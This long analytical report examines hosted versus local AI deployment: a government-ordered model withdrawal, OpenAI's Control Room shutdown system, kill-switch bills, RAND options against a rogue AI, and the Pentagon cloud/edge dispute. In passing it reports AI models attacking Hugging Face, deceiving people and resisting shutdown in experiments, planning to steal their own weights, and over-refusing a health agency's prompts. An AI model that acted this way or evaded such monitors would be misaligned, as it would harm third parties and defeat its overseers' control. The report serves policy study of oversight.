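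Anthropic said the order came abruptly, in a letter that gave no specific details of the government's concern. But *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked the company to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Both accounts can be true, because a request to withdraw the model voluntarily makes sense only before a binding order. Anthropic probably knew that officials wanted Fable withdrawn, but not that they would compel it that day. Its customers had a few hours' warning at most.

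The government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic said that officials had described it only verbally, and that it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The company also said that the technique found a few minor, known flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, but the government's letter gave outsiders little information to check its account against.

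Access came back in stages. In the last full week of June, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the cut-off. At the same time, and perhaps in exchange, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

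For supporters of central hosting, the shutdown of Fable 5 is good evidence that withdrawal works. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had the model, and it was gone the same evening. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, compared the order with the American attempt to restrict exports of encryption software in the 1990s, and noted that such attempts have generally failed. The comparison suits published weights better than hosted models, because people could copy encryption software and carry it abroad, while Fable 5's users could reach the model only through machines whose operators obeyed the order.

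Supporters of local control see the same evening as evidence of how much users depend on one company and one government. A hospital in Manchester that had built its software on Fable 5 would have lost the model because an American department sent a letter to an American company, based on evidence the hospital could not see. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep its best models from Britain. When the US government began to restore access, it started with American organisations.

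The suspension probably did less damage because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed online. But switching models takes more work than changing a name in a settings file. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every product that called the suspended models, and to check contracts, data rules and validation requirements before moving the work to another model. A business that depended on abilities only Fable 5 had would have had no substitute.

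Anthropic objected mainly to how the government used its power. The company said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a process would reduce the risk of an arbitrary shutdown for American companies. It would help foreign customers less, because they would still depend on a law they had no say in.

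### Halting a job in 35 seconds

Withdrawing a model prevents people from using it but may not stop the developer's own jobs, in which thousands of copies may be writing and running code inside a research cluster. In November 2026 OpenAI described a system that can halt these jobs. According to its *Control Room*, the system connects every research job that uses a model to produce output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

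The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under training. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. Each time a job requests more model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if the job has been terminated.

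The process should take no more than 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the machines briefly store recent permissions instead of checking them at every request. OpenAI says it is working towards an immediate stop.

If Control Room breaks down, or somebody turns it off or tampers with it, the machines refuse all requests until it recovers. This design, which engineers call "failing closed", prevents a model from escaping control by disabling Control Room, but it also means that a fault can stop legitimate research. OpenAI can accept such interruptions to experiments, but a hospital might not accept them in a system that monitors patients.

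The 35-second figure applies only after a person or program has decided to stop the job. In September OpenAI told members of Congress that automated alerts went to researchers and security engineers, who would pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, as The Next Web (2026) reported. A stop could therefore take just over half an hour. OpenAI said its goal was fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. By November it had automated shutdown for at least one such case, in which the job stops by itself if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

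Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs with frontier models, and the company is extending it to its other research. It does not cover ChatGPT or the API, which OpenAI runs on a more centralised system where it says it can already take models offline. Control Room also cannot reach a copy of the weights outside OpenAI's clusters.

Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo what the model has already done. If an agent has started an ordinary program on another company's server, that program will keep running without the model, and someone has to find it and stop it separately.

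OpenAI had to halt work on a larger scale after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. It paused frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code, then restored the work job by job. This shows that a developer can stop much of its own research when it is alarmed enough. Other companies might take longer to act, especially if they had to shut off a product that makes money.

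### Laws that would let governments order a shutdown

The June directive used export controls, which govern who may receive a technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to create a law specifically for switching off AI. They introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

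The bill would require powerful AI systems to have a way to be shut down, according to the writer Alex Goryachev. The secretary of homeland security could order a developer to use it in what the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Ted Lieu's office explains that this means a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. CPO Magazine reports that a developer that failed to obey could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in September, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

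The bill is narrower than the June directive because it would require a dangerous incident, while the government acted against Fable 5 over a method of misuse. But the bill also goes further, because an export order restricts who may use a model, while a shutdown order could also stop the developer's internal work.

The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The term "recall" comes from the law on physical products, where a manufacturer can ask people to return a faulty kettle. A developer can comply if it hosts the model. If it has published the weights, it can remove its own download page and shut down its own service, but this doesn't affect copies that people already have.

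### Weights that people have already downloaded

Suppose a government decided that GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, was too dangerous for the public to have. Its developer, Z.ai, could delete the file from its website, and Hugging Face and other download sites could do the same. But every person, company and intelligence agency that had already downloaded the model could still run it and share it.

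Almost universal cooperation would not be enough. If each of n people who hold a copy deletes it with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that no copy survives is:

chance that every copy is gone = pⁿ

If 100 people hold copies of a model and each is 99% likely to delete theirs, the chance that every copy is deleted is about 37%. With 1,000 holders, it is about one in 23,000. Anyone who keeps a copy can make as many more as they want. The real odds are worse than these figures suggest, because the people least likely to cooperate are also the ones a government would most want to stop.

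A government could still make a published model harder to use by telling cloud companies not to run it and download sites not to carry it. This would discourage casual users and anyone who needed thousands of copies at once, but the government could do little about a group with its own server.

A person with a local copy can still turn it off easily, by closing the program, deleting the file or pulling out the laptop's battery, without anyone's permission. If their own AI is misbehaving, they can be more certain of having stopped it than a customer of a hosted service, who can close an account but cannot check what the company's machines are doing. It is harder to stop a copy on somebody else's computer.

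The permanence of published weights also benefits users. A government department running an open-weight model on its own servers in June 2026 could have kept using it throughout the dispute between Anthropic and Washington. But a developer cannot publish weights for hospitals without also making them available to criminals, and nobody can cut off either group's access afterwards.

### "Just unplug it"

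The common reply to fears about advanced AI, that people can always unplug it, is true for a model on a laptop. For larger systems, six properties can make it hard to work out how to shut the system down, or hard to do so. Any one of them may be enough, and a system can have each to varying degrees.

A system may do its damage before anyone reacts. If 10,000 agents, the number OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, kept working during a 30-minute check of an alert, they would complete 5,000 hours of work. The 35 seconds that Control Room then needs would add 97 hours.

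Concealment can keep an AI system running, because people do not switch off a system that seems to be behaving. OpenAI could switch off the models that attacked Hugging Face, but that ability was of little use to Hugging Face until someone at OpenAI knew there was a reason to use it.

Engineers design large services so that no single failure can stop them. Claude, for example, runs in several companies' data centres, so cutting the power to one building would disrupt some users for a while but leave the rest of the service running. This redundancy is useful in a fire, but it makes a deliberate shutdown harder. A hosted model can still be shut down by ordering the few companies that run it to switch it off, which is roughly how the June withdrawal worked.

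**Dependence.** Switching off a system may hurt the people who rely on it. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies resist turning off a source of revenue. It adds that companies found reasons to dismiss each incident in which they saw an AI planning to steal its own weights. OpenAI's research pause is only a partial counterexample, because research has no paying customers. The June withdrawal is a better test, because Anthropic did switch off its best product. But it acted under a legal order, had a nearly equivalent model ready to take over, and began working to restore access the same day. A model that ran payment systems or power grids would be much harder to do without.

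An AI system, or the people who benefit from it, may resist a shutdown. Gruetzemacher, whose work on responding to such incidents appeared in May 2026, points to experiments in which AI systems deceived people and resisted shutdown. These experiments show that a model can behave this way in a test, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would succeed against engineers who control the hardware. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

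The more copies of an AI there are, the more copies someone has to switch off. Open-weight models already spread through copying, though people make all the copies. If an AI made unauthorised copies of itself on other people's machines, its developer would have no list of which machines to check.

Cloud hosting helps most with redundancy and spread, because a few parties control the off switches. It may make dependence worse, because so many people rely on the same service. On local hardware, one model failure or shutdown doesn't affect everyone, but nobody can stop every copy with a single decision. Speed and concealment are problems in both places, and a host has an advantage in dealing with them only if it monitors its machines well.

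### An AI already spread across networks

The hardest AI to switch off is one that is already running on machines around the world and that nobody can stop at the source. Vermeer (2025) examined this case for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed that the AI could survive without human maintenance and threatened catastrophe soon, and he looked for global measures that the United States might take quickly and alone. He found three: shutting down the internet, detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, and releasing other AI tools to fight the rogue one.

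Vermeer considered three ways to shut down the internet. The aim would be to keep the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating.

- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the large backbone companies withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, however, and automatic systems would try to reverse the change.
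- **Names.** The domain name system translates a web address into the number that computers use. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the more practical option. But stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly. The names exist mainly for the convenience of people.
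- **Cables and exchanges.** Crews could disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 of these exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, besides satellites and private links. The job would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer thinks it would probably slow traffic rather than stop it.

Industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and armed forces all rely on the internet. Vermeer expects that shutting it down would cause massive economic harm and significant harm to human well-being if nobody had prepared for the loss. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from every machine without using the internet to organise the work.

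A shutdown would immediately cut most people off from hosted services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but any model already on a local machine would keep running, whether it belonged to a defender or was part of the threat. Defenders who wanted AI help would need to have a model on their own hardware beforehand, as Hugging Face did in July.

The other two options look no better. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics, but the pulse is strong only over a limited area:

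detonations needed = area to cover ÷ area of strong pulse = 15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

That would cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless metal building cuts the field strength inside it about tenfold. Many computers would therefore probably survive, but power grids might not. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer also discusses AI tools, some that would compete with the rogue AI for computing capacity and others that would find and delete it. These tools are speculative and could get out of control themselves.

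Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary and concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, but this result depends on severe assumptions. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and noted that these would probably be better when officials can identify specific targets. Central hosting is valuable in an emergency because it keeps the largest concentrations of computing power in places officials already know about.

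Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". He argues that a response to the second kind comes too late, and that societies have to invest immediately in making themselves harder for an AI to attack. Gruetzemacher also reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, so the two papers are not fully independent. An internet shutdown is, at best, an extremely costly way to regain control. If a capable AI could route around it, the money would be better spent on protecting power, water and hospitals in advance.

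Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommends that developers prepare containment measures they can use quickly and adapt to the incident, and that governments help protect model weights from theft. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack, because the answer would affect how other countries responded. They also needed to know this before they could tell whose machines to switch off.

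## The Pentagon dispute over cloud and edge deployment

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over two limits on how the US military could use Claude. OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and argued that keeping its models in the cloud would prevent anyone from using them in fully autonomous weapons. If OpenAI is right, a developer can enforce a rule about what its model does by controlling where the model runs.

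US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for such weapons. It also thought that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with large amounts of data.

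In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the defence secretary), gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems.

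### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and updated on 2 March, sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

To protect these limits, OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, never on edge devices, and use its own safety software, including classifiers it could update. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would also stay involved, and the contract would restrict what the Pentagon could do. OpenAI argued that its models could not power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon needs a model on the weapon itself and OpenAI does not put its models on edge devices.

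OpenAI also published several clauses of the contract, which support much less than its description does.

| OpenAI's description | What the published clauses contain |
|---|---|
| The models run only in the cloud | Nothing |
| OpenAI controls the safety software | Nothing |
| Cleared OpenAI staff are involved | Nothing |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | A ban on directing them independently, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
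| No high-stakes automated decisions | A ban only where the same rules require a person's approval |
| No mass domestic surveillance | A ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Later changes in law or policy will not loosen the limits | A date for the 2023 directive on testing autonomous weapons, but none for the rules on human control |

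The missing protections may be in parts of the contract that OpenAI did not publish. The published part allows "all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had refused. On weapons, it adds little to rules that already bound the Pentagon. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control over some kind of weapon, and no law required it either, the published clause would apparently no longer forbid that use. OpenAI disagrees, saying the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today.

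OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it, but OpenAI would first have to discover the breach. Its promise on weapons therefore depends heavily on where the models run and who supervises them.

### A wall or a gradient

According to The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, Anthropic had already considered the same idea. During the negotiations, someone suggested that the Pentagon could promise to keep Claude in the cloud and out of weapons. Claude might then summarise intelligence before an operation, but it would not make the decision to kill.

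Anthropic rejected this because it saw the boundary between cloud and edge as gradual. Drones can work together over mesh networks, in which machines pass messages to one another, and these networks can include cloud data centres. Armed forces design drones to survive alone but have good reason to keep them connected, because a drone linked to a more powerful model can act more intelligently.

The Atlantic's account relies on one unnamed source, so it is weak evidence of what each side offered, but the technical argument does not depend on that source. The Decoder reports that a Pentagon programme called Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability is working to move computing closer to the fighting. A rack of servers on a ship near the front could reasonably count as either cloud or edge, and the published clauses do not define the difference.

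### The same drone with and without a link

Suppose a small armed drone is searching for enemy vehicles. An onboard chip runs simple software that keeps the drone in the air and can steer it towards a chosen object. A much larger model in a data centre examines the pictures the drone sends back.

If the enemy jams the link, the large model can no longer see anything or give any orders. Any new choice of target has to come from the software on board. OpenAI's argument works here, because a drone with none of its models on board cannot use one to choose a target. (The large model could still have sent a list of targets before the link failed, which the drone then attacks by itself.)

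Now suppose that the link works. The drone sends a picture, the model picks out a vehicle and orders an attack, and the software on board carries it out. Nobody has approved the target, and the model's weights have never left the data centre. The main technical limit is the delay:

delay = time for the signal to travel there and back + time the model takes to answer

A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 km up. When a drone sends a picture through it to a model in the cloud, the picture and the reply each travel up and down. The total distance is about 144,000 km, which takes about half a second at the speed of light. If the model takes another half second to answer, the order arrives after one second, and a drone flying at 100 km an hour has covered 28 metres. This delay is too long for dodging a tree, which the software on board can handle, but short enough for choosing a parked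 truck as a target.

OpenAI's rule therefore prevents its models from running a weapon that works without a network, but it does not stop them from running a connected weapon with no human involved, which is the danger Anthropic's limit was about. On this point Anthropic has the better argument. OpenAI's rule still has some value, because an army that expects jamming wants weapons that can fight without a link, and it could not run OpenAI's models on those.

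A working link also lets the host intervene, since every picture and order passes through its servers. OpenAI's safety software could recognise an attack order and block it. In the connected case, then, the cloud provides protection only by making supervision possible.

Even a host that reads every request may not know how the answers will be used. The question "Where are the vehicles in this picture?" could come from an analyst writing a report or from a weapon. To tell them apart, OpenAI would need to know which system sent the question and what that system did with the answer.

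Limiting where a model runs gives even less protection against surveillance. The Atlantic reports that the talks collapsed because the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans, which could include their search histories, movements, card payments and questions to chatbots. That work would naturally be done in a data centre. OpenAI seems to accept this, because it lists cloud deployment among its protections against autonomous weapons but not among those against mass surveillance, which are its safety software, its staff, the contract and existing law.

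### A cloud the developer cannot enter

OpenAI can supervise its models only if it can reach them, and Anthropic cannot reach the copies of Claude in the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic's lawyers wrote in *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April with a federal appeals court in Washington, that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" and cannot operate any classifiers or other monitoring software there. Anthropic's engineers can work on a deployed model only with security clearances and the Pentagon's permission, and under its oversight.

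Anthropic had an obvious interest in arguing this, since it was trying to show that it could not sabotage anything, but the government produced no evidence against the argument. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government version of Claude still includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was a "purely contractual limit" that it had no technical means to enforce.

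"Cloud" means that users reach a model over a network, on machines they do not run. The developer may not run those machines either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces Anthropic's early lead at the Pentagon partly to Amazon, which began a partnership with the US intelligence agencies in 2013 and built secure data centres for classified material. Anthropic supplies a copy of Claude for such a system, and the Pentagon and its contractors run it. Officials can connect to the model to use it, but Anthropic has no connection through which to control it. This makes Anthropic more like a company that has sold a machine than one that provides a service.

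### Whether OpenAI can check how its models are used

OpenAI says its arrangement will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the red lines. In a classified cloud, this would require a classifier inside the system, a way to bring in updates, someone with permission to read the alerts, and the power to stop the model. Cleared OpenAI staff could do much of this in person, instead of through a remote control connection. OpenAI's claim could therefore be true, and Anthropic's lack of access does not disprove it.

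However, the Pentagon decides who holds a clearance and who may enter its systems. OpenAI would therefore need the Pentagon's permission to carry out inspections, and the published clauses give OpenAI no right to continue them if the Pentagon objects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business, so he is not neutral, but the published clauses contain little to refute his criticism.

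OpenAI could settle much of this without revealing secrets. It could publish the terms that determine who may turn off the classifiers, who reads the alerts, and whether an alert blocks an answer immediately or only creates a record. It could also say whether its staff can examine requests themselves or see only what the Pentagon selects.

### The Pentagon's case against asking permission

The Pentagon's main worry was that it depended on one supplier. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, recalled asking himself "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight. He raised this with Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised that they had no alternative to Claude.

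Some military decisions also leave no time for a discussion. Michael's example, in Pirate Wires, was missile defence from space, where the defender has 90 seconds to see a missile, tell it from decoys and shoot it down. He argued that this has to be automated, and said that Anthropic was open to the idea. (If a cloud model could answer within a second, as in the drone example, even this would not necessarily require a model on the weapon.)

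Michael also told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denies ever seeking a role in operational decisions and says it offered contract language giving up any veto. If Michael's account is accurate, he was right to object, since nobody can negotiate an exception while a missile is in the air. But a contractual limit does not stop a running model, so the military could act first and face a dispute with Anthropic afterwards.

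Refusals are a more realistic danger because they don't require a connection to the developer. A model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them on any machine. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and the court saw no sign of malice. A developer's safety choices can therefore obstruct a government customer without any sabotage. Testing models in advance and having a second supplier both reduce this risk.

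The dispute is also about who should decide how the military uses AI. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defended the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if the military depends on its AI but the supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Amodei had accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, but they are not evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, said the solution was to cancel the contract.

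The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivering it. By July, the Pentagon had stated in a new decision that the designation did not depend on what access Anthropic had after deployment, according to MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* (2026).

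Testers cannot try every possible input, so a poisoned update is a more plausible threat than a remote off switch, which does not exist. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so the same worry applies to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's account of its agreement makes the Pentagon's position harder to understand. If OpenAI has full control over safety software that it runs and updates, the Pentagon has given it more power to interfere with a running model than Anthropic ever had. If OpenAI lacks that control, it is less able to verify how its models are used than it told the public. The Pentagon could reply that it trusts OpenAI but not Anthropic. The court in California found that "trust" was the only remaining factor specific to Anthropic.

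Hegseth's announcement also put pressure on Anthropic through its hosting companies. He barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and one of those contractors, Amazon, supplies much of Anthropic's computing infrastructure. If Amazon had obeyed the order, Anthropic could have lost a large share of the machines that serve its ordinary customers because of a dispute about military use. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such an order.

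### How the courts ruled

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that one designation was unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and that the company's open insistence on contract terms was nothing like the covert sabotage the law was written to prevent. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

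The designation under the other law, passed in 2018, went to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges seemed inclined to support the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

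Those two judges upheld the designation on 25 September, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk covered by the law, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. He thought the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. It does not revive the designation that Lin struck down, or the wider ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

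The concerns that Katsas and Rao raised in May would apply to a model on any machine. The Pentagon already controlled the computers that ran Claude, and Anthropic could not access them, but this did not remove the doubts about how the model might behave. Local control protects a customer from a supplier's interference after delivery, but much less from whatever the supplier trained into the weights beforehand.

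On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction. A win would not require the Pentagon to use Claude again, and Anthropic has not asked the court for that.

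## What happens when the connection fails

Most interruptions to hosted AI in 2025 and 2026 were caused by ordinary technical faults, such as an oversized file or a botched network repair. Emil Michael worried about a different cause, that a supplier's safety rules might stop Claude during combat. The cause determines who loses access to the AI and whether a model on a local machine would still work.

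| What fails | Example | How long it lasted | Would a model on a laptop still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own link | Internet shutdowns in Sudan, April 2026 | About 3.5 hours each, ten times | Yes |
| A shared cloud service | Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | 14.5 hours | Yes |
| A shared routing service | Cloudflare, November 2025 | Nearly 6 hours | Yes |
| The model provider | OpenAI, 25 July 2026 | 85 minutes, in two spells | Yes |
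| Electric power | San Francisco, December 2025 | Into the following days in places | Until the battery runs out |
| The data centre, through attack | Amazon's sites in the Gulf, March 2026 | Amazon warned of a "prolonged" recovery | Yes, if it has power |

### Outages at shared services and model providers

Governments sometimes cut users' internet access on purpose. Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026) counts ten shutdowns in Sudan in April and three in Iraq in June, all meant to stop cheating in national exams. Hosted models stayed available to the rest of the world during the shutdowns.

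The Amazon outage began with two copies of a program that updates the addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. One copy was running late and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. The other copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), servers that were already running carried on, but customers could not reliably start new ones for most of the outage. An AI service that needed neither the database nor extra capacity could therefore have kept answering. AWS names no AI services among those affected, so the outage is better evidence that a lot of software shares one dependency than that AI users were harmed.

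The Cloudflare outage disrupted ChatGPT and Claude, among other services, as SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reported. Cloudflare's network carries traffic between visitors and about a fifth of the world's websites. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive, Prince (2025), explains that a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The file became too big for the software that routes traffic, and the software crashed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Because the fault was in the network between users and the models, users could lose access even if the models were working.

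On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's API got errors for nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the errors to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure supplier. After a partial recovery, the supplier's automatic defences against attack triggered a second round of failures. OpenAI (2026) attributed another outage two days later to its own incompatible configuration update, which disrupted the service that checks users' logins.

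On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) compares the companies' incident records and finds that all three had problems at once for 93 minutes. Grok's maker reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, OpenAI a routing error, and Anthropic an unspecified infrastructure problem. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers have identified no common cause. The overlap may have been a coincidence, or the three may share a supplier they have not named.

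Disruption seems to be getting more common, though the best-known figures exaggerate the trend. Ookla, which collects user complaints through its Downdetector site, counted 6 days of high disruption on AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026). But complaints also rise when more people use a service. Users reported almost no problems with Claude in early 2025 but filed about 315,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, as its use grew quickly. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) reports that typical daily complaints about ChatGPT nearly halved between April 2025 and April 2026.

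### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third in Bahrain damaged its infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported that drone activity disrupted the Bahrain site again later that month.

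Cloud companies divide each region into several "availability zones", separate data centres that back one another up. This protects well against a fire or a local power cut. But the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which defeated backup plans that relied on the surviving zones (Christian 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing app Careem had outages. Amazon told customers to restore their systems from remote backups and move their work out of the Middle East. Some government agencies, banks and hospitals could not legally do this and had to wait, because data-residency rules required them to keep their data in the country.

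The effect on AI is much less clear. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the US military runs Claude on Amazon's cloud for some intelligence work, and that an Iranian news agency said Iran had hit the Bahrain site deliberately, to learn how such centres support the enemy. Nobody has shown publicly that the strikes interrupted any military computing. The strikes show that a data centre is an easy target, because an attacker can shut it down by hitting the cooling units and generators, which stand in the open, without hitting the servers.

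### Why cars and robots keep control on board

A car cannot wait for a distant computer to tell it to brake. While a message travels to a data centre or a remote worker and back, the car keeps moving:

distance covered = speed × round-trip delay

Robotaxi companies employ remote staff who advise a car when its software can't confidently choose what to do. Waymo, the largest, says the typical delay to its American staff is about 150 milliseconds each way. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, includes figures from several companies. The table converts some of them into distances, assuming equal delays in both directions except for Motional, which reported 300 milliseconds one way and 80 the other.

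| Link | Round trip | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the US | 0.30 seconds | 4.2 m | 8.3 m |
| Motional | 0.38 seconds | 5.3 m | 10.6 m |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 0.50 seconds | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 1.00 second | 13.9 m | 27.8 m |

When a car is controlled over a network, the connection delay adds to the time that a person or a model needs to decide. If a child steps into the road 10 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the car gets there in 0.7 seconds. A half-second round trip over the network would use up most of that time before the brakes came on. If the connection drops altogether, many robotaxis are designed to pull over.

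Companies therefore put steering, braking and the detection of obstacles on board, and use the network for questions that can wait, such as whether a road is closed. (Tesla is a partial exception, since its remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour.)

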